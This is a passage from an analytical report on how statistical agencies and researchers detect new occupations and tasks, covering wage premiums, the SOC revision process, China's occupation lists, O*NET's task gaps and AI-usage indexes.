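If new work requires expertise that few people have, employers should have to pay more for it. Lin found a premium of more than 30 percent in 1990 and 2000, but he could only compare occupations with many new titles to those with few. Autor and colleagues had individual answers, so they could compare people within the same occupation. Before any adjustment, workers in new titles earn 15.6 log points more than others (for small differences, a log point is about 1 percent). The gap falls to 2.7 among people in the same occupation, and to 1.8 after also adjusting for personal characteristics, industry and county. Most of the raw difference arises because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations.

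The adjusted premium is larger for more recent titles:

| When the title entered the index | All new titles | Technology-linked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–1999 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970s | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

The figures are in log points and compare workers in new titles with similar workers in titles that existed by 1970.

Autor and colleagues believe the premium fades as more people learn the skills. That is plausible, but all these wages come from the same survey years, so the effect of a title's age can't be separated from differences between cohorts of titles. The 1970s titles may have paid well when new, or may never have paid much. In support of fading, Autor and colleagues point out that the pattern appears in both technology-linked and other titles, and it is hard to see why newer titles of both kinds would be inherently better paid.

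The 1950 results suggest that the premium's fading as titles age is not the whole explanation. In 1950, titles that had appeared since 1930 were about as young as the 2000–2018 titles are in the recent surveys, yet their premium was only 1.4 log points after the same adjustments. The comparison is loose because the 1950 earnings data contain known errors, but the two figures should be closer if age alone set the premium. New work probably has no standard premium that an analyst could look for.

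Another problem with using high raw pay to find new titles is that it would pick out software roles and miss much of the new work in services. Compared with workers in titles from before 1970, and before any adjustment, workers in technology-linked titles from 2000–2018 earn about twice as much, while workers in other titles from 2000–2018 earn about 10 percent less.

*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. When a technology is new, 57 percent of the jobs associated with it require a college degree, and 80 years later 34 percent do. The number of jobs associated with a technology peaks about 35 years after its introduction. Demand for scarce skills therefore appears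 long before most of the jobs, at least for technologies that spread, which gives some reason for optimism about early detection.

Pay is most useful for checking a possible new occupation that analysts have already found by other means. If people with a new title earn more than others in the same occupation, industry and place, the title is less likely to be just a new name for old work. This isn't proof, since employers may give fashionable titles to people they already pay well. Lin suggests that the extra pay may compensate workers for the risk of entering an occupation that might not last, in which case a high premium could mark a role that is about to disappear. The lack of a premium is weak evidence against a title, because many real specialties outside technology pay about the same as related work.

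### Where new titles arise

New titles also follow spending, which is visible before the titles exist. Autor and colleagues studied the large factories that the US government financed during World War II, comparing counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. They left out the neighbors of plant counties and the major manufacturing centers. In 1940, before the plants, the two groups had about the same share of workers in new titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the plant counties, and in manufacturing the gap was 0.61 points. Nearly all of the difference came from technology-linked titles.

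Most of it also seems to have come from local people changing jobs. Workers who already lived in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than similar workers elsewhere to hold a new title ten years later, a modest effect given that about 5.7 percent of all workers in the comparison held one.

In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, Autor says that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations." One wartime program is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but *New Frontiers* adds some support. In that paper, Autor and colleagues found that new titles appeared faster in occupations where changes in the population's age structure raised demand. This helps explain the many new titles in personal services, where few inventions have raised the value of what workers do.

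Both results suggest monitoring places and occupations where demand is about to grow. Governments know years ahead how many old people there will be and where large plants are being built. The evidence does not show which new titles will appear, and the wartime effect is too small to predict much about any single county.

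## How an occupation gets an official code and a published count

Autor and colleagues could count people with new job titles because they had access to confidential survey answers. Almost everyone else depends on published tables, which list a new occupation separately only after OMB gives it a code in the SOC. OMB approves new codes about once a decade, and BLS then needs roughly four more years to produce a full count.

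### What the committee looks for

The SOC groups its 867 detailed occupations into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. According to BLS, people who ask for changes are mostly interested in the detailed occupations. Each detailed occupation has a definition whose first sentence lists the duties that all its workers perform. Later sentences may add optional duties or name groups to include or exclude. For example, the definition of survey researchers includes social scientists who mainly design questionnaires but excludes statisticians, who have their own code. A new role is hard to define this way because the proposer has to find duties that all its workers share, and employers often disagree about what the job involves.

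The SOC Policy Committee, which BLS chairs, handles most of the revision of the list for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its members come from 18 federal agencies and components, and it judges proposals by ten classification principles. According to OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), the notice that opened the current revision, a proposal for a new occupation should address three of these principles in particular.

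One requirement for a separate code is that the work differs from that of existing occupations. Education and training matter only in some cases, such as physician assistants, who must have graduated from an accredited program. A different employer or subject is not enough. For example, the committee refused a separate code for school social workers because they do much the same work as other social workers.

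BLS or the Census Bureau must also be able to collect and report data on the occupation. The committee sets no minimum size. A small occupation may qualify if its workers are concentrated in a few industries or places, where a survey can find them, while a larger one spread across the economy may not. This requirement is harder to meet for a new freelance trade than for a new factory job, because only the less detailed household surveys cover the self-employed.

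The remaining principle is continuity, which OMB added in the last revision. A new code should disturb existing data series as little as possible, and users should be able to match it easily to the 2018 codes.

BLS lists ten kinds of evidence that help the committee: a title for the occupation, the duties, how they differ from those of other occupations, the job titles in use, the number of workers, their industries, their education, any licenses, their tools, and any professional associations or unions. OMB considers the description of duties the most important. Most of the other items are easier to supply for an established occupation than for a new one. A role that a few thousand people have held for three years, for example, rarely has a license, a standard degree or a union. The committee doesn't require all ten, and it also does its own research.

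### The 2018 revision

BLS reports that the last revision took over five years, though the public part was shorter. OMB published an opening notice in May 2014 and a second notice, with the committee's recommendations, in July 2016. It announced its final decisions on November 28, 2017, according to *Ask Your U.S. Representatives to Co-Sponsor the 9-1-1 SAVES Act*, a campaign page of APCO, the main association of emergency dispatchers. The Congressional Research Service's *911 Telecommunicator Reclassification* also dates the start to 2014. OMB had earlier planned to begin in 2013, so the five years probably include preparation before the opening notice. The revision added a net 27 detailed occupations, with the largest changes in computing and healthcare.

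The committee received more than 6,300 comments on its 2016 recommendations. Its replies, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses*, show why proposals succeed or fail:

| Proposed occupation | Outcome | Code that covers the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Special education teaching assistants | New code, because they also teach social and life skills | Their own |
| Mobile developers | No code; too little information | Software developers |
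| Web administrators | No code; duties overlap and the title has several meanings | Several, including web developers |
| Product managers | No code; duties vary too much | Many |
| Sustainability analysts | Recommended in 2016, then dropped because of overlap | Several, including environmental scientists |
| Mechatronics engineers | No code | Engineers, all other |
| Music therapists | No code; agencies could not collect the data | Therapists, all other |

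Most of these decisions look reasonable, but the refusal to give mobile developers a code is troubling. By 2016, people had been writing smartphone apps for a living for about eight years. The committee refused the code because the one comment requesting it didn't include enough information, not because the work was too similar to other programming. A sizable new specialty can therefore be left out of a revision because nobody has prepared a good case for it.

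A proposal doesn't gain from having more supporters. The committee groups comments by topic, judges their substance, and disregards arguments about how important the work is. Special education teaching assistants got a code after a single comment. By contrast, 4,466 comments, about 70 percent of the total, asked the committee to rename police, fire and ambulance dispatchers "public safety telecommunicators" and move them to the protective services group, alongside police officers.

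To decide on the name, the committee searched job advertisements and position descriptions and found that 93 percent used "dispatcher" or a variant and 4 percent used "telecommunicator". It also reviewed more than 1,000 job titles that people had reported to the ACS and BLS's employer survey, 17 percent of which used some form of "telecommunicator". It recommended keeping the old name. OMB adopted the new name but refused the move.

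The committee checked a title that thousands of people had already put forward by measuring how common it was in advertisements and survey answers. Running the same search regularly for titles that nobody has proposed would be more useful for detecting new occupations early.

### Where workers without a code are counted

BLS acknowledges that people in a residual category may do quite distinct work. However, a new role that grows out of an old one usually stays in the old one's code, as mobile developers did, and many roles end up in several codes at once. A sudden rise in a residual category is therefore a less helpful warning than it would be if every new role went there.

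According to the Office of Management and Budget's *2010 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2009), solar installers were classified in several occupations before 2010, including heating and air-conditioning mechanics and the residual category for installation, maintenance and repair workers. Marketing specialists had also been split, between market research analysts in the science group and public relations specialists in the arts and media group. Someone tracking any one of these codes would have seen only part of an occupation's growth, mixed with changes in unrelated jobs.

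A new code also distorts the figures. Installers previously counted as heating mechanics are reclassified, so heating mechanics seem to lose jobs while a new occupation appears at nearly full size. An analyst who directly compared the years before and after the change would record both task displacement and task creation, even though neither may have happened. OMB publishes tables that link old codes to new ones, which show where a break occurs but not how many workers it affected.

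### The 2028 revision and AI roles

The committee began planning the next revision in December 2023. OMB published the opening notice on June 12, 2024, and took comments until August 12. It proposed keeping the ten principles, the coding guidelines and the major groups unchanged. It asked specifically whether to add an occupation for care workers, how to classify emergency dispatchers, and whether to combine some production occupations. It included care workers and dispatchers because Congress had raised them. The notice names no AI role, but OMB invited proposals for any occupation that changes in technology might justify.

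The second notice should show which new occupations the committee recommends, but OMB does not seem to have published it by early December 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had planned for the committee to send its recommendations to OMB by the end of 2025 and gave no date for the notice. In September 2025, the committee was still reviewing comments and doing its own research, according to the BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). So nobody outside the process knows what, if anything, the committee will propose for AI roles.

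The schedule now looks tight. BLS expected to publish the final structure in spring 2027, for use from 2028. The final decisions came eight months after the second notice in the 2010 revision and sixteen months after it in the 2018 revision. If the second notice appeared in January 2027, the same intervals would put the final decisions in September 2027 or in May 2028, after agencies are due to start using the codes.

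The second notice does not settle which occupations get a code. Sustainability analysts were in the 2016 recommendations but lost their code after the comments. In the 2010 revision, OMB added solar photovoltaic installers, wind turbine service technicians and genetic counselors after the second notice. The SOC is occasionally ahead of the census title index. For example, Quartz found that the title for genetic counselors entered the index only after 2010.

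Several groups have asked for new codes. *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the administration that took office in 2025, argues that the SOC omits or inadequately describes large language model engineers, blockchain developers and sustainability engineers. It proposes testing new codes in pilot programs with state workforce agencies, at a cost of $500,000 to more than $10 million over two years. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) has again requested a code for education researchers. The committee rejected its previous request, despite 537 comments, because it classifies researchers by the work they do, not their subject.

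That reasoning is a problem for many AI roles. The committee could easily treat engineers who build applications with language models as it treated mobile developers, and list them as an example under software developers. Like "web administrator", "prompt engineer" covers different duties at different employers. Roles with distinct duties that employers define consistently have a better chance of getting their own code, but somebody will need to document them for the committee.

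### From a code to a count: data scientists

Data scientists got their own code in the 2018 SOC. In a 2012 Harvard Business Review article, Thomas Davenport and D.J. Patil traced the title to 2008, when Patil and Jeff Hammerbacher led data teams at LinkedIn and Facebook. Others had already done similar work under other names.

| Date | Event | Years since 2008 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Patil and Hammerbacher adopt the title | 0 | Davenport and Patil |
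| May 2014 | OMB opens the 2018 revision | 6 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| November 2017 | OMB announces its final decisions | 9 | APCO |
| November 2018 | BLS starts collecting employers' answers under the new codes | 10 | BLS employer survey |
| May 2021 | Reference month of the first full estimate | 13 | BLS employer survey |
| March 2022 | BLS publishes that estimate | 14 | BLS employer survey |

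After OMB approves a code, BLS has to change its survey forms and instructions so that employers report the occupation separately. Its employer survey, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), then collects answers in half-yearly rounds and combines six rounds in each estimate. Some of the answers in the May 2019 and May 2020 estimates still used the old codes, and BLS published data scientists together with the residual category for mathematical occupations. The May 2021 estimate, the first in which all six rounds used the new codes, was about 106,000 data scientists.

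Pooling makes estimates for small occupations more reliable but less current. If an occupation grows by 50 percent a year, its size in six half-yearly survey rounds, from the present back to two and a half years ago, would be 100, 82, 67, 54, 44 and 36 percent of its current size. These figures average 64 percent, so a simple average would understate the occupation by about a third. BLS's actual method is more elaborate, but it still has to use older survey responses to estimate current employment. The error is largest for the fastest-growing occupations, which are the ones an early warning should find.

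Even then, some codes may not get a usable figure. The Office of Foreign Labor Certification's *Technical Release Notes for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Update* (2026) cover the wage figures that the office applies when employers want to hire foreign workers. The notes say that, for the year from July 2026, the office may have to combine some 2018 codes, and that others may have no wage estimate because of limits in the data. The figures refer to May 2025, so they were 14 months old when the office began using them.

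Household surveys can adopt new codes faster, but the census list has only 570 codes, so many SOC occupations share one.

According to a 2024 article on JD Supra, a legal news site, BLS and the Census Bureau are not expected to release data under the 2028 codes until some time after 2028. If BLS keeps to the timetable it followed for data scientists, an AI role that gets a code in 2028 will have its first full count in spring 2032. A role that misses the 2028 revision would have to wait for the next one, which OMB plans for 2038, and would get its first count in about 2042.

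### The case for revising slowly

The agencies have good reasons not to add codes every year, and the main one is comparability. The first SOC came out in 1977, and the census used the 1980 version, but few other federal sources did. The major sources did not all follow the same list until the 2000 edition, which let analysts compare wages from one survey with the age or education of workers from another. Each revision disrupts some of these series. OMB tries to limit the damage, and in 2010 about four out of five detailed occupations had no substantive change in coverage. It also schedules revisions for the year after an update of the industry classification, so that agencies can adopt both together. Since 2018, it has also timed them for the start of a five-year set of ACS interviews.

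Sampling error is another reason. If a survey were a simple random sample, the standard error of a count, as a share of the count, would be about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the sample who work in the occupation. An occupation of 10,000 people has about 125 ACS cases a year, which gives a standard error of 9 percent and a 95 percent margin of about 18 percent either way. Five years of interviews reduce the margin to about 8 percent. For an occupation of 1,000 people, the margins are 55 percent for one year and 25 percent for five. Real margins are larger, because the ACS interviews whole households and some groups respond less than others. Yearly counts of such a small occupation could not show whether it was growing rapidly or not at all.

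The agencies also promise to keep survey answers confidential. If two companies employ nearly everyone in an occupation, a published average wage could reveal what they pay, so the agencies may have to withhold it. This partly offsets the advantage that concentrated occupations have under the committee's rules, because the agencies can easily find workers in these occupations but may be unable to publish the results. This may apply to AI safety researchers, many of whom work for a few companies.

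These arguments justify having few codes and changing them rarely, but they are much weaker reasons for publishing nothing about roles without codes. OMB noted in 2009 that, between revisions, the committee could update its job title files and decide where new occupations belong in the existing structure. A yearly list of the most common titles that coders can't find would not break any data series, and with a sensible minimum number of cases it would not identify anybody.

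### Recognition without a count: China

China adds occupations far more often than the United States does. On September 9, 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security and other departments recognized 11 new occupations and 23 new specialties under existing ones. According to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026), this was the eighth batch since 2019 and brought the total to 121. The SOC gained a net 46 detailed occupations in its two revisions between 2000 and 2018 and has gained none since.

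The process is also quicker. In early July the ministry proposed 12 occupations, including digital twin engineers, who build virtual copies of physical systems, and opened a public consultation. China Daily's *China set to unveil 12 new occupations* (2026) lists AI agent developers among the proposed specialties. About two months later the ministry approved 11 occupations. It defines an occupation as new if the national classification does not yet list it, a fair number of people already do it, and it has reasonably mature skills of its own. The definition sets no fixed threshold for "a fair number" and does not require that any survey be able to measure the occupation.

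The difference comes from each list's purpose. OMB designs the SOC only for statistics and disregards other uses when revising it. China's ministry uses recognition to organize training. It writes national standards for each new occupation to guide vocational courses and skills assessment, and practitioners become eligible for government support. A name and a description of the work are enough for these purposes, and waiting ten years would delay the training and support.

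But the announcements give no employment figures, so the list cannot show how many jobs new work has created. An occupation with 500 workers counts the same as one with 500,000. Official priorities probably also affect which roles get on the list. Seven of the 11 new occupations, or 64 percent, are digital or green. China Daily's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital and green professions* (2026) puts the share at nearly three-quarters because the ministry counts microgrid administrators in both groups. The list also includes old work, such as making incense.

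More than 20 of the 72 occupations that China recognized in the five years before July 2026 relate to AI. Their recognition is evidence that officials consider AI work established enough to deserve training standards, and it came years before any comparable U.S. decision. But China would still have to survey workers to count its AI agent developers, and it would face the same problems of small samples and ambiguous job titles as BLS.

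## Task databases and the tasks they miss

The census title index and the SOC can register new work only after it has a name, and much new work never gets one. A lawyer who now spends part of the week checking briefs drafted by an AI system keeps the old title, as Base Power's electricians do. A list of tasks can record such changes, and the main one in the United States is O*NET's. Most research on which jobs AI could affect starts from that list, so a task missing from O*NET is usually missing from the research too.

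### How a task gets into O*NET

O*NET replaced the DOT in 1998. Analysts drew its first task lists largely from the DOT's job definitions, which they condensed heavily. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) extracted 114,873 task entries for 12,374 occupation codes from the 1977 DOT, but only 20,024 entries for 974 codes from the 2018 release of O*NET. An O*NET occupation therefore covers about 13 DOT occupations on average, and many specialties that once had their own entry now share one.

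The change also made the records harder to compare over time. Lin could date a title by comparing editions, but the two task lists word the same work so differently that a sentence's absence from one list is weak evidence that the work was absent. The study had to match tasks by meaning, and it allowed one old task to correspond to several new ones.

O*NET now lists about 18,800 tasks for 923 occupations, or roughly 20 each. Its *Task Statements* file marks each task as core or supplemental and gives the number of workers who answered questions about it. For survey researchers, 26 workers answered questions about the task of conducting surveys and collecting data.

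These workers receive a questionnaire that lists the occupation's existing tasks. For each task, they say whether they do it and, if so, how often. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the answers to estimate each task's share of an occupation's work, assuming that all its tasks take equally long. Workers can also write in tasks that the questionnaire leaves out. Analysts review these and add the ones they accept to the Emerging Tasks file. O*NET can move an emerging task to the regular list when it next revises the occupation.

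The main delay comes from the survey schedule. According to O*NET's *What's New* (2026), the August 2026 release updated task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations that have data from workers or experts. The three releases before it updated job titles, software skills and other items, but no task ratings. At 205 occupations a year, a full round takes about four and a half years. If an occupation's ratings came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, they would next be updated around the start of 2027.

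Small samples add to the delay. If 5 percent of the people in an occupation have started doing a new task, the chance that a sample of 26 includes none of them is about 26 percent (0.95^26). If only 2 percent do the new task, the chance rises to 59 percent. Even when the sample includes such a person, she has to notice that the task is missing and bother to write it in. The August release updated emerging tasks for only 49 occupations, so at least three-quarters of the occupations surveyed had no such update. Either little had changed in the others, or the write-in question misses many of the changes.

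O*NET updates some other items faster by using job advertisements. In February 2026 it revised the job titles of 635 occupations this way, and in May it added more than 50 links between software and occupations. A new tool can appear in an occupation's profile years before any task that uses it. The software list is therefore a useful early hint, though it doesn't show what people do with the tool or whether the work is new.

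### Why a fixed list hides new tasks

Matching job advertisements to O*NET's tasks seems like an easy way to keep its task list current, since employers post new advertisements every day. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) presents TaskMatch, a tool built for this partly because O*NET updates infrequently and uses small samples. TaskMatch picks out the sentences in an advertisement that describe tasks, then looks for the O*NET task closest in meaning to each one.

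Matching job advertisements to a task list can show within weeks that employers want a listed task more or less often than before, but it can't add a task to the list. If an advertisement asks for someone to test whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, the program can drop the sentence for lack of a good match or assign it to the nearest old task, perhaps something about testing software. The new work then goes uncounted or inflates the count for the old task. The dropped sentences would be the program's most useful output for detecting new tasks if somebody read them.

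Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, make the same objection to Skills-OVATE, a European system that classifies vacancies using a list of skills and occupations maintained by experts. They also point out that O*NET's task list for computer programmers changed little between 2015 and 2026, although programmers' work changed greatly. Matching more advertisements to that list would only produce more frequent counts of the same tasks.

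### What workers report when researchers interview them

The most direct test of O*NET's completeness is TaskNet, a Stanford project that builds task lists from interviews (Wang, Haupt and colleagues 2026, *TaskNet*). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab issued the paper in October 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it in November. For six occupations, an interview system collected 132 workers' descriptions of their everyday work, and software standardized the resulting 2,726 reports and merged them into 202 task statements (Nordqvist 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*). Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202 statements, though this does not mean that they added them to the database. Another 318 workers rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

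O*NET lists 118 tasks for the same six occupations. Of TaskNet's 202 statements, 79 have no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refine an existing description. Sample size doesn't seem to explain the gap, because TaskNet interviewed about 22 people per occupation, no more than O*NET surveyed about the survey researchers' task. The gap more likely comes from how workers were asked, since a worker given a questionnaire of 20 tasks mostly confirms or rejects them, while one asked to describe her week can mention anything.

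O*NET tasks with no match in the interviews are harder to interpret. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026), TaskNet matched 75 percent of O*NET's 118 tasks, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of these may be obsolete, and others may be too rare to have come up in 22 interviews.

TaskNet covers more tasks than O*NET, but the size of the gain depends on the test. It covered 89 percent of the tasks reported by workers who had not contributed to the list, compared with 79 percent for O*NET. It covered 72.5 percent of the activities in employers' job advertisements, compared with 70.2 percent for O*NET, a small gain for a list with 71 percent more entries. The workers' reports are probably biased toward TaskNet because they came from the same project as the list. Advertisements are a more independent test, though employers leave out much of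 what a job involves.

The main weakness of O*NET for early detection is that a task missing from it need not be new. According to EconoTimes, a research post by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for paid projects, attributed only five of 137 new or refined task statements, about 4 percent, to AI creating or reshaping the work. The five include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Some of the others may be new for other reasons, but most are probably old work that O*NET never listed. Treating every gap as a sign of AI-created work would therefore have very low precision. Interviewing workers in the same occupations again would help much more, because a task that workers mention in 2028 but didn't mention in 2026 is more likely to be new.

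Such rounds need not be expensive. Mercor's *Lawyer — O*NET Occupation Study*, a recruiting notice for what it calls "a new, more accurate version of O*NET", offers lawyers $73 an hour for a one-time survey or interview. At that rate, 22 one-hour interviews in each of O*NET's 923 occupations would cost about $1.5 million in pay. Ratings, software and staff would add to the cost, but most workers would be paid less than lawyers.

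### What the gaps do to estimates of AI exposure

An occupation's *exposure* to AI is roughly the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which set the pattern for later studies, started from the 19,265 tasks then in O*NET. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. An occupation's score is the average of those judgments over its tasks.

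Missing tasks change both the top and the bottom of that fraction. Suppose O*NET lists 20 tasks for an occupation and 10 are exposed, or 50 percent. Interviews then add 13 tasks, about the average number that TaskNet found. If 10 of these are exposed, the score rises to 20 out of 33, or 61 percent. If only two are, it falls to 36 percent. EconoTimes reports that TaskNet's lists moved the estimates in both directions, so no single correction would fix the published scores.

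The gaps probably matter more for a single occupation than for a broad ranking. Chen and colleagues scored exposure using tasks taken from Chinese job advertisements instead of O*NET. Across 359 to 432 occupations, their scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.79 with four published American measures. That is good agreement given the different countries, languages and task lists, but it leaves around 40 percent or more of the variation unexplained, enough to mislead a college deciding whether to expand one program.

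Agreement among American measures is less reassuring, because they often share inputs. *Who Counts as Exposed* (2026) builds a new index on O*NET's tasks and compares it with the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings and with a measure by Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic used those ratings to build its measure, so the two benchmarks are not independent. All three measures also omit any task that O*NET lacks.

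An exposure score also can't show task creation, because even a complete task list covers only the work that people already do. A high score might mean that AI will take over much of an occupation, or that people in it will soon spend their time on tasks that nobody has listed.

### Building the list from job advertisements

Chen and colleagues derive tasks from employers' own words in job advertisements instead of sorting the advertisements into O*NET's existing tasks. They use 752.6 million advertisements that appeared on China's five leading recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026.

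1. *Remove duplicates.* The advertisements contain 116 million distinct job descriptions.
2. *Extract phrases.* A language model reads a sample of 2.31 million descriptions and splits them into short phrases, each with one action or one condition. It separates what the worker will do from what the candidate must have, such as a license. This produces 7.3 million different task phrases.
3. *Merge phrases that mean the same thing.* A program groups phrases by meaning, and a language model judges about 520,000 doubtful pairs. "Maintain client relationships" absorbs 797 wordings, while "equipment maintenance" and "client maintenance" stay apart. The result, after some pruning, is 44,479 tasks.
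4. *Write search patterns.* Five language models each write text patterns to find every task, and the researchers keep the set that best reproduces the counts from the sample.
5. *Search every advertisement.* One computer can run the patterns over the whole archive in hours, so the monthly updates are cheap.

The expensive judgments are about the boundaries between tasks, so their cost doesn't grow with the number of advertisements. The 520,000 comparisons cost about 3,300 yuan, or less than $500.

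The researchers also plan to check each month what share of newly extracted phrases matches none of the 44,479 tasks. If that share kept rising, they would rebuild the list to cover the language employers are using. This check is the most promising feature for early detection, but it has no track record yet. The team built the list in early 2026 from data that covered the whole period, so it had no time to go out of date. After a rebuild, they could search the old advertisements for the new tasks and see when each one first appeared, which would let them measure recording lags in months.

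The method is weakest for rare tasks, which include most new ones. On descriptions that the researchers had held back from pattern selection, the patterns' counts correlated at 0.80 with the language model's, and agreement was worse for tasks with few mentions. The correlation measures only agreement between two automated methods, because people checked the occupation labels but no human benchmark exists for the tasks. Agriculture employs a fifth of Chinese workers but is essentially absent from the platforms in the archive. The advertisements also don't show whether anyone took the jobs.

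Even so, the archive clearly shows where recent change came from. The researchers scored every task from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how much of it a language model could do and whether the worker has to be on site. They then tracked the average scores of advertised tasks on three platforms from late 2023 to April 2026. To isolate change within occupations, they recalculated the averages with each occupation's weight held at its level in the last quarter of 2023.

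| Average score of advertised tasks | Actual change | Change with the occupation mix frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to language models | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| On-site presence | +0.054 | +0.010 |
| Manual skill | +0.050 | +0.004 |

Most of the shift toward on-site and manual work came from changes in which occupations employers advertised. Changes within occupations account for about a fifth of the rise in on-site presence and less than a tenth of the rise in manual skill. The changing mix of occupations lowered average exposure to language models by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that.

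A related comparison tracks occupations and groups of tasks separately. An occupation that scored 0.1 higher on exposure lost about 12 percent more of its share of advertisements, while a group of tasks that scored 0.1 higher lost about 8 percent more of its share of mentions. Chen and colleagues conclude that tasks last longer than the jobs that contained them. The comparison is loose because the two calculations use different weights and denominators. It also does not show that AI caused the losses, since sales jobs, which had some of the largest, would also decline in an ordinary downturn.

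Chen and colleagues cite a contrasting study by Atalay and others, which found that most of the change in tasks over a century of American newspaper advertisements happened within job titles. The two findings are compatible if employers can change whom they hire within months but take years to redesign jobs. Counts of advertisements by occupation would then show a shock first, and task lists would matter more as the years passed.

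Many new tasks could have appeared without changing the Chinese result much. If accountants switch from preparing invoices to checking ones prepared by AI, the average score hardly moves as long as the two tasks score about the same. The frozen mix also gives no weight to occupations that entered the data after 2023, so any tasks they brought count as a change in the mix. Measuring task creation would require counting the tasks that are new to each occupation, which the archive should allow.

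The advertisements also show differences within an occupation that O*NET's single national profile averages away. For Chinese accountants, bookkeeping and tax make up 68 percent of task mentions in the lowest-paid jobs and 49 percent in jobs that pay 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a month, where compliance and data analysis take up more of the work. A new task that starts in an occupation's lowest- or highest-paid jobs could be common there long before it changes the average much.

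### Sorting AI conversations by task

The requests people send to AI systems give AI companies another daily record of tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025) introduced the method behind the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. Claude first arranged O*NET's roughly 20,000 tasks into a hierarchy, with broad groups at the top and single tasks at the bottom. Clio, a tool that summarizes conversations without exposing individual users, then used the hierarchy to assign conversations to tasks. When a task belonged to several occupations, the method split the conversation equally among them.

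This works well for measuring how far AI has spread across known tasks. Anthropic found more than 3,000 tasks in the January 2026 edition, about a sixth of O*NET's list, and the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations. Their share fell to 19 percent in February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. People may have been using AI for a wider range of old tasks. Some of the fall could also come from new tasks that the system had spread over the nearest old ones, and a classification that uses only O*NET's list can't separate the two.

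Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) still depends on this mapping. To compare occupations, it assigns a task to each work conversation and links that task to the occupation that typically performs it. The comparison doesn't include the share of work that fits no listed task, so readers can't judge how much the mapping distorts the results. Publishing that share every month, with a description of the most common unmatched requests, would make the index useful for detecting new tasks with little extra work.

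The June edition adds some categories from outside O*NET. One system sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 types such as reports, apps and email drafts. Another groups similar requests into clusters. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the design of AI agents is among the clusters that grow most on weekends. These clusters are a better place to look for new tasks than the O*NET mapping, although weekend projects may never become paid work.

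Linking tasks to typical occupations also hides changes within jobs, because people often use AI for work outside their own field. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 23 percent were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other things. If a manager uses Claude to write software, the index counts the session under software developers and records no change in the manager's job.

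OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that some tasks from outside a worker's usual occupation become a recurring part of how that worker uses AI, and suggests that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. These tasks are new to the occupation even if O*NET already lists them under another one. The company can find them in usage logs only if it knows the user's occupation.

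*What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares chat logs with a national survey that records workers' occupations and the tasks for which they use generative AI. It finds that measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities that occur in many occupations. A new specialty that involves much writing could easily go unnoticed in such a category. The survey also shows that in most of the occupations and tasks it covers, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so an occupation's average is a poor guide to what its early adopters have started doing. Surveys can also ask about new tasks directly, but few do so regularly.

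### The request to modernize O*NET

In June 2026 the Department of Labor asked the public how to modernize O*NET and CareerOneStop, its website for job seekers, and took comments until August 10. According to PeerTA's *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (2026), a summary for welfare agencies, the department wants a platform that is easier to use, works on phones and better reflects regional labor markets. The summary does not list finding new tasks sooner as an aim, though some commenters raised it.

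The National Career Development Association, which has more than 7,000 credentialed members, wants O*NET to be more timely and to cover AI-related tasks and differences between jobs within an occupation. It supports using job advertisements and AI classification, but only as supplements. It argues that O*NET should not present them as equal to validated survey data unless they meet clear standards, and that every item should come with its source, date, method and level of confidence.

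That is a sensible compromise between speed and reliability. Career counselors need a stable list they can trust, and TaskNet and the Chinese archive show how much unverified material a faster method brings in. O*NET is already moving in this direction. In September 2026 it published a plan to expand its 57 measures of working conditions to 81, with additions such as remote work and electronic monitoring. It described the new definitions as groundwork for collecting information with AI's help.

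The Emerging Tasks file would be a natural place to apply NCDA's rule to new tasks. If many advertisements or interviews mention a task that the list lacks, O*NET could add it there, labeled as not yet confirmed by a survey. O*NET could then use the occupation's next questionnaire to ask workers whether they do the task, which is much easier for them to answer than a question about which tasks are missing from the list.

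## Finding new occupations in job advertisements and résumés

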